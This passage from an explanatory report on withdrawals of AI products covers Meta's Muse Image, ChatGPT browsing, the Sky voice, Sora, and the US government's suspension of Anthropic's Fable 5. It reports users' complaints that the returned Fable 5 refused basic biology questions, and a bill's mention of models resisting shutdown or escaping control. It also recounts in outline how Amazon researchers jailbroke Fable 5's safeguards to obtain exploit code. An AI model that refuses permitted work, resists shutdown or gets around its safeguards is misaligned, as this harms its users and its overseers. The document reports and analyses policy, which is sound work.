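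Meta removed only the use of other people's Instagram accounts, although some coverage suggested that all of Muse Image had gone. The model stayed in Meta AI, along with more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories and, in some countries, image generation in WhatsApp chats. PPC Land notes that users can still upload photos of a particular person for the model to work into a new image. Somebody who saves and uploads a stranger's public photo can therefore presumably get much the same result as before, within Meta's rules against violent, sexual and defamatory images. The law firm CMS points out in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the underlying technology wasn't particularly novel. The withdrawn feature had mainly made such images easier to create and made creating them seem normal.

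People and groups outside Hollywood also objected to the feature, although *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) credits Hollywood with the reversal. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and Privacy International criticised it. *Meta muzzles Muse* (AdNews, 2026) reports that the Australian MP Allegra Spender publicly opted out, and Veiga describes ordinary users sharing instructions for opting out. Meta also had legal reasons to avoid a new privacy dispute. Tubefilter reports that four states' attorneys general were pursuing it over allegedly deceptive data practices.

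If Meta had cared only about Hollywood, it could have excluded well-known performers' accounts from the feature and kept it for everyone else's. Instead it removed the feature for all accounts, which suggests that the wider complaints mattered too. But CAA and SAG-AFTRA had both asked for an opt-in rule covering everyone, so an exemption for stars might not have satisfied them. The Muse Image case fits the bargaining-power claim, but it also fits the explanation that Meta was simply responding to a large number of angry people.

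### Copyright and the right of publicity

Part of Hollywood's leverage comes from copyright and the right of publicity. Copyright gives the owner of a creative work control over copies and adaptations of it. It can protect a newspaper article or a cartoon character but not a face, so performers rely on the right of publicity, which is control over the commercial use of one's name, face or voice.

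In the US the right of publicity comes from state law, and states differ on how far it reaches, especially after death. California protects a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years, while some states end the right when the person dies. Georgia's highest court ruled in 1982 that the right survives death, in a case over plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. Free speech limits the right in every state, so a news report or a satire can usually show a real person without permission. It is often unclear whether an AI-generated video counts as speech or as commercial use.

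Many states give everybody, famous or not, the right to control commercial use of their face and voice. A film star can base a claim on the fee that an advertiser would have paid. But a private person's face seldom has a market price, so suing may cost them more than they could win.

Performers are also well placed to get the law changed. In September 2024 California's governor signed two bills on digital replicas of performers, AB 2602 and AB 1836, at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA. Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI’s Sora 2* reported that there was still no federal law on the subject in October 2025.

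### Publishers and ChatGPT's browsing feature

An early OpenAI case concerned copyright. In May 2023 the company gave paying ChatGPT users a test version of Browse with Bing, which let the chatbot read web pages. Users found that ChatGPT sometimes printed the full text of paywalled articles when asked. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* reports that the head of Microsoft's Bing noticed the problem about a week before OpenAI shut the feature down. He said that Bing's own chatbot had a mechanism to prevent this and that he would let OpenAI know.

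OpenAI switched off browsing for everyone on July 3. In a post that Digital Trends reproduces, the company said it wanted to "do right by content owners". Browsing returned on September 27. CMSWire reports that it now followed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid.

There is no sign that a publisher had threatened OpenAI over browsing, which could count against the bargaining-power claim. But publishers own valuable copyrights and could sue, and OpenAI may have acted before they did. Almost any voluntary withdrawal could be explained as fear of somebody powerful, though. OpenAI did at least give up a popular feature for three months to protect copyright owners, even though the known fault affected only requests for the text of paywalled pages.

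### Scarlett Johansson and the "Sky" voice

Johansson's complaint is a clearer test, because one person made it and the facts proved less favourable to her than they first seemed. Sky was one of ChatGPT's five voices. Many listeners thought it sounded like Johansson, who had played an AI system in the 2013 film *Her*.

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the following sequence:

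- **May 2023:** casting directors invited actors to audition and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. They drew up a list of 14, from which OpenAI chose five.
- **June and July 2023:** the five actors recorded in San Francisco.
- **September 11, 2023:** Sam Altman asked Johansson to become a sixth voice. She declined a week later.
- **September 25, 2023:** the five voices, including Sky, went live.
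- **May 10, 2024:** Altman asked Johansson's team whether she might reconsider.
- **May 13, 2024:** OpenAI presented GPT-4o, with a more natural way of speaking to ChatGPT.
- **May 19, 2024:** OpenAI paused Sky.

OpenAI added Altman's approaches to Johansson to this account only in a May 22 update. Those approaches, and the word "her" that he posted on social media around the time of the GPT-4o demonstration, were the most awkward parts of the story.

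In a statement printed by Quartz, Johansson said that her closest friends couldn't tell the voice from her own, and that her lawyers had written twice to ask how OpenAI had made it. She said OpenAI then "reluctantly" took Sky down, according to Fortune (2024). She released the statement on May 20, the day after the pause. People online had already noticed the resemblance, but OpenAI paused the voice before Johansson had publicly accused it of anything, so her lawyers' private letters apparently had more effect than the public row that followed.

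The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* cites documents, recordings and interviews that support OpenAI's claim that it hired Sky's actor months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The actor's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*, and a recording of the actor's first voice test sounded identical to Sky. OpenAI supplied some of the documents, and the agent spoke anonymously. The dates still rule out the simplest accusation, that OpenAI hired an imitator because Johansson had turned it down, but not the possibility that somebody at OpenAI liked the voice partly because it recalled the film.

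Johansson might still have had a case. After the singer Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford advertisement in the 1980s, Ford hired an impersonator, and the courts ruled for Midler. The head of the US recording industry's trade association told the Post that Johansson's case might be strong too. An intellectual property lawyer was more cautious, saying that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson, and that OpenAI would have trouble explaining why Altman had contacted her again just before the launch.

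OpenAI gave up the voice six days after the launch, even though it insisted the voice was lawful and had a reasonable defence. This is good evidence for the bargaining-power claim. Legal risk explains some of the decision, but a lesser-known actor with the same resemblance and equally doubtful case would probably have waited longer for OpenAI to act.

The woman who voiced Sky was one such actor, and the dispute went against her. She said through her agent that the backlash sometimes felt personal because it was "just my natural voice". OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as their voices remained in its products, so the pause may also have cost her money.

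### Sora and its three rules

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes realistic videos with sound, in an app where people could share them. The app had a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Sora is an especially useful test of the bargaining-power claim because OpenAI started with a different rule for each of three groups and changed how it treated all of them within three weeks.

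| Whose likeness or work | Rule at launch, September 30, 2025 | After complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | OpenAI required consent, but its filters let some people through | Same rule, stronger filters |
| Dead public figures | Users could depict them freely | King blocked; other estates may ask |
| Copyrighted characters | Users could depict them unless the owner opted out | OpenAI promised owners control similar to opt-in |

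OpenAI told studios and talent agencies during the week before launch that they would have to ask explicitly to be left out, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Disney did so, The Express Tribune reports. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned that OpenAI was opening itself up to lawsuits, in The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025). OpenAI launched the app anyway, and users made videos of Pikachu and Mario, and one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs.

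Within days, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people, and to let them keep their characters out of Sora entirely. He also offered them a share of Sora's revenue. He presented the change as a lesson from real use, writing that with a product out, OpenAI could "do more than just theorize". This is the argument for iterative deployment again, but it doesn't fit very well here, because OpenAI didn't need a public launch to learn that studios dislike unlicensed videos of their characters, and Disney had already refused.

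Pressure on OpenAI continued after Altman's post. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, complained that infringing videos had spread across Sora and social media, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, said that owners couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. His point is the main objection to any opt-out rule, which leaves finding and reporting misuse to people who may not know it is happening.

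#### Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead public figures

Users also made videos that showed King altering his "I Have a Dream" speech. Fortune (2025) reports that his daughter Bernice King said the app was using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way. On October 16, just over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that Sora would stop depicting him while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

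*OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) reproduces part of the announcement, in which OpenAI accepted that people have strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control". OpenAI let other estates ask for removal, as Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* explains, but it did not require permission for every dead public figure, as this principle would if fully applied. Figures whose heirs were unknown or not paying attention therefore stayed available. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had begged fans to stop sending her videos of her father.

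#### Bryan Cranston and living performers

The consent rule for living people had been in place from the start, but Sora still produced the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. Cranston reported this to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On October 20 he, the union, OpenAI and three organisations representing agents and performers issued a joint statement, reproduced by SAG-AFTRA (2025). OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its filters and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

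According to the statement, only the enforcement of opt-in for performers had changed, although some news reports described the policy as new. All the signatories backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised digital replicas. Sean Astin, the union's president, said that OpenAI's policy "must be durable" and called for such protections to become law. His concern resembles that of the attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy, who warned that a new owner could drop voluntary limits.

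#### Disney's licence

Copyright owners could seek licensing deals as well as removals. Disney, which had kept its characters out of Sora at launch, later agreed to license more than 200 of them for use in the app, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. The deal, which also provided for a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, was not yet final and still needed board approval. It excluded the characters' voices and all human actors. The union SAG-AFTRA said in a statement printed by Fanboy Factor that Disney and OpenAI had both contacted it about the deal and assured it that they would meet their obligations to performers.

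The Disney deal shows that leverage can come from more than the threat of a lawsuit. OpenAI wanted Disney's characters because people enjoyed making videos with them, so Disney had something valuable to offer, while King's family could only object.

### Whether ordinary people gained too

Ordinary people gained most from the Muse Image reversal, because Meta removed the feature for every public account. The change to ChatGPT's browsing also helped small websites, since anyone who runs a site can write a robots.txt file. When a company ends a feature or changes a default, the protection reaches people who never complained. But in the King and Johansson cases, OpenAI blocked one man's likeness and paused one voice, and other people had to make their own requests.

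Sora's rule for living people falls between these. The joint statement promised control to "all artists, performers, and individuals", so a private person formally had the same right as Cranston. But Cranston had a union and an agency to take up his case, and OpenAI could easily recognise his name and face. A private person would have to find the video alone and persuade the company to act.

Private people also face a somewhat different danger, which filters designed around famous names do little to prevent. A video model can produce a film star from a name because the star appears many times in its training data. To depict an unknown person, a user normally has to supply a photo, as people did when they used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of private individuals.

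Powerful complainants did not always get what they wanted. The studios had advance notice and could object before Sora's launch, but OpenAI kept its opt-out rule until after the videos had spread. Dead public figures remained available by default even after the King estate complained. The evidence on failed complaints is probably incomplete, because a studio or star who privately asks for a change and doesn't get it may never mention it.

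How much OpenAI had to give up helps explain these results. It lost little by giving up one voice out of five, or one historical figure. Familiar characters were a large part of what made Sora fun, and OpenAI responded to their owners by promising better controls and offering to share revenue. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union, which supports the claim that their complaints mattered, though none of these groups got the app closed.

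OpenAI closed Sora for its own reasons. It announced the closure on March 24, 2026, about six months after the launch. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A spokesperson told Engadget, in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on research useful for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also describes OpenAI as short of computing power and wanting to put its money into products for businesses.

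The complaints may have made Sora less attractive to keep, since unlicensed characters had been one of its draws. But OpenAI had already reached a truce with the performers and a deal with Disney, so the timing suggests that it closed the app because of cost. According to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), the closure also meant winding down the Disney deal. Disney had kept its characters out of the app at launch and then negotiated a licence for them, but it couldn't keep the app running. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora's videos had received no redress, and closing the app did not remove copies already posted elsewhere.

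## Whether governments should be able to order a withdrawal: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company shut both down for everyone. Anthropic had much less choice than OpenAI, which decided for itself when to close Sora. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

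Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds the risks unacceptable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5's risks were that serious.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

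Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way of prompting the model that got past some of the safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On Thursday, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

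The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency said Fable 5's guardrails could indeed be removed.

An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it did not describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

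The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who previously led the administration's AI policy, said officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official calls the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replies that the company never had the option to cooperate voluntarily.

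These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. More than four hours passed between the one o'clock call and the order, which left time for officials to plead and for Anthropic to argue that the finding was minor. But Anthropic could hardly have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes, since the eventual repair took more than two weeks. Of the two options in "fix it or withdraw it", only withdrawal was realistic by that afternoon.

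It is also unclear what the government had agreed to before the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that nobody objected.

### The government's case

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards. Only those safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. If Amazon's researchers could get past some of them within days of the launch, a hostile intelligence service might get past more. Sacks argued that it was hard to call a bypass minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one.

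Speed matters because nobody can undo an attack or take back the answers that a foreign laboratory has already collected to train its own model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the resulting argument for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose that each day Fable 5 stays online carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage and wouldn't have been possible with another model. The expected loss is $10 million a day. If closing the model costs its users $5 million a day, the government should close it. Now suppose that tests on the third day put the chance at 1 in a million. The expected loss falls to $100,000 a day, and the government should reopen the model at once. The evidence that justifies closing a model on Friday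 night may therefore not justify keeping it closed the following week.

Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that had little to do with Amazon's report. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

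One administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," the official said. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Officials gave different public accounts of what would end the shutdown. Sacks said the government would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official says the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not meet that condition itself. Semafor reported a third concern, that a China-linked group had gained access to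 Mythos, though Anthropic says the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. In fuller tests that Anthropic reported later, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All the models that Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could also write the same demonstration code.

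If these results are right, an attacker who used Amazon's technique gained nothing they couldn't already get from other public models. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the outcome, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said Amazon's researchers had found the flaws by asking the kind of questions that people who defend software ask every day. Moussouris is an outside expert, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. A group of cybersecurity experts also signed a letter urging the government to reverse its decision.

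Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading don't fully address the NSA's concern, because they cover what Amazon's researchers got from the model, while the agency seems to have judged what a capable attacker might get by going further. The basis for that judgement isn't public. But Anthropic said that its own teams, the US and British governments and private firms had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities.

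The Commerce Department's own testers may have weakened the government's case. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments belong to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the experts to whom Kessler pointed thought well of safeguards that the NSA considered removable, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

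Anthropic also argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases. Every model has some jailbreak, and the company doubts that anyone can yet build one without any. The argument holds if any jailbreak justifies a shutdown. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. A rule that covered jailbreaks only in models above that bar would have affected only Anthropic in June, and then its competitors as they caught up.

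The bar is also a possible innocent explanation for why the government singled out one company, but some people suspected revenge. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, and the original warning did come from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. The public evidence can't establish the motive, partly because the government had no published standard that anyone could check its decision against.

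### Added risk or dangerous capability

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could apply. A model fails an incremental-risk test if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. It fails a capability test if it can do something dangerous, even if existing tools can do the same.

Anthropic's defence depends on the incremental test. If a jailbreak reveals only what GPT-5.5 will do without one, withdrawing Fable 5 considerably harms American companies and their allies and denies an attacker almost nothing. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability test, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may get it too late. The capability test is also easier to apply, since officials need to know about only one model rather than every tool in the world. But it is broader, because nearly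 every frontier model can do something an official could call sensitive, and he worries that agencies will choose it for its convenience whether or not it is right.

The two sides were partly applying the tests to different things. Anthropic compared the output of one jailbreak with the output of other models. Officials were thinking about the whole of Mythos, which Anthropic itself described as exceeding everything else available. The government could therefore have accepted the incremental test and still closed Fable 5 if it had good evidence that the jailbreak gave access to much more than Amazon's researchers had obtained, but it has not published any such evidence.

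### A licence requirement by letter

The order was an export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". That is why the order covered a Canadian in Seattle as well as one in Toronto, and also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

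Commerce normally adds controls by publishing a rule that the public can comment on. It can move faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

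Lawyers doubt that either power extends this far, mostly because Fable 5 is a hosted model, so users abroad receive its answers but not the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued opinions stating that remote use of software is not an export if the user gets no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government didn't yet have that power.

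Commerce could reply that access to a model's answers amounts to access to the model, because a rival can train a copy on enough of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can't easily read. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though an engineer can work backwards to it from object code with enough effort. By the same reasoning, a chat with Fable 5 probably shouldn't count as a deemed export just because a rival could use the model's answers to copy it.

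Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat particular answers as controlled information if they would help someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models themselves and named no dangerous outputs. It also applied to every foreigner in the world, including citizens of close allies, although the rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis in the public record for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

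Opinion seems to have hardened against the order once people could read the letter. On June 15, when the letter's legal basis was still secret, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, then told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

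No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Future cases could easily end the same way, because a shutdown of a few weeks can do damage but would end before most lawsuits were decided. A developer that needs the government's permission to restore access also has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

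### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model, because Anthropic knew exactly which organisations had Mythos 5 but not exactly who was using Fable 5.

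Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to help write standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own account is more detailed:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
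- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and let it test the repairs.
- The company will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard.

Fable 5 also returned with the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Within days, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

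The classifier's security value is doubtful if Anthropic's tests are right. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same code. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers obtained can presumably still get it. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution against people extending the technique to abilities that only Mythos has.

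The government accepted imperfect safeguards. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. If officials could approve a model with a small remaining risk on June 30, they could have said on June 12 how small the risk had to be.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

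Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It has started drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column below applies these criteria to Amazon's technique, using what Anthropic, Moussouris and the NSA have said about it.

| Criterion | What scores high | Amazon's technique |
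|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than existing tools allow, even if already an expert | Low, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Disputed between Anthropic and the NSA |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and needs little skill | Possibly high, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple |
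| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Possibly high, if ordinary defensive questions were enough |

The scale would help two engineers explain to each other why they disagree. It would not have decided the June dispute, because the result depends heavily on how the scores combine, and Anthropic's outline gives no weights or thresholds. If Amazon's technique scored 1, 2, 5 and 5 out of 5, the average would be 3.25, which looks fairly serious. But a sensible rule would probably dismiss any jailbreak with a very low capability gain, because a trick that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless however easy or widely known it is.

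The capability criterion also builds in the incremental-risk test, which Anthropic argued for, so an official who prefers the capability test would have no reason to accept the criterion. The draft is about how developers should respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately if it confirms one in the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The draft doesn't cover when a government may step in or who does the scoring if the developer and the government disagree.

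### Voluntary review and the threat behind it

On June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. After what happened to Fable 5, this arrangement seems less than entirely voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow this path. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

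OpenAI seems to have taken the withdrawal as a warning. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider release followed in July. The government got a staged launch without sending a letter. That may well be safer, and it avoids breaking products that people already use, but it leaves nothing for a court or a rival company to examine.

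The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them (Center for American Progress, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House later that month contains commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so it can't give the government a new power to order a withdrawal. Commerce can still invoke its disputed export powers in the next case.

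### What a fair procedure would need

Critics of the June order include people who favour government control of AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer has backed every serious attempt to make AI oversight open to review, calls the shutdown reckless and objects to the lack of any rules for it. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the administration had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the June order, and said that the law did not require them to.

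Regulators can act quickly and still explain their decisions. When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in 2023, it published its reasons, limited the order to data from Italy and later listed the conditions for lifting it.

In July a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the secretary of homeland security order a large developer to limit or shut down a model. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

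| | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials' judgement that a model poses a security risk | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control |
| Possible measures | A licence requirement for all foreign nationals | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown, in proportion to the incident |
| Consultation | No interagency review | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence |
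| Explanation | A private letter without details of the threat, according to Anthropic | A report to Congress |
| Appeal | No timetable; a customer sued after 11 days | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then a federal appeals court |
| Penalty for disobeying | Criminal and civil penalties | Up to $20 million a day |

The bill's short deadlines suit the argument for stopping first and checking later. The order would stay in force during an appeal, so a dangerous model would stay unavailable, but officials would have to reconsider within days. If they missed the deadline, the bill would treat their silence as a refusal, so they would have less reason to hurry. The choice of measures matters just as much. An order against Fable 5 could have blocked every cybersecurity request while leaving people free to translate documents or plan lessons. Commerce used a power that distinguishes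 between people by nationality, although the danger depended more on what they asked the model to do.

A fair procedure would also need a published standard. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests frontier models before release, under agreements with the main labs, but no public rule connects a test result to a particular restriction. With such a rule, Anthropic would have known before June 9 what kind of jailbreak could get its model shut down, and officials would have found it harder to treat one company more harshly than another. The government would also have to show the developer its evidence. It could show any secret evidence to Anthropic staff with security clearances or to an independent panel. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models down.

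Agreement on this still looks distant. Anthropic wants Congress to write binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, and Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must step in if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The kill switch bill wouldn't have covered Fable 5. It defines an incident as an event such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping control or acting in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and nobody has shown that their technique hurt anyone. The bill would also leave Commerce's export powers unchanged. Congress would therefore have to decide separately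 whether officials may order a model withdrawn before any harm has happened, when the evidence is a forecast and the developer's own forecast will nearly always be more optimistic.

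## The case against abrupt removal: what users lose

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the government's order in June 2026, including those who had never asked it about cybersecurity. Critics of abrupt removal argue that developers and governments should weigh such losses against the danger a withdrawal prevents.

Businesses and researchers lose work they have built around a model. A company may spend months finding instructions that make a model behave reliably, and the replacement model may respond to them differently. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models also cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies. Suppose a team uses a model to sort survey answers by topic every year. If the developer retires that model, the team can't easily tell whether a change in the results comes from the respondents or the new model.

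Other users lose a chatbot they had become attached to. The research on withdrawals is mostly about these users, and much of it concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT twice.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

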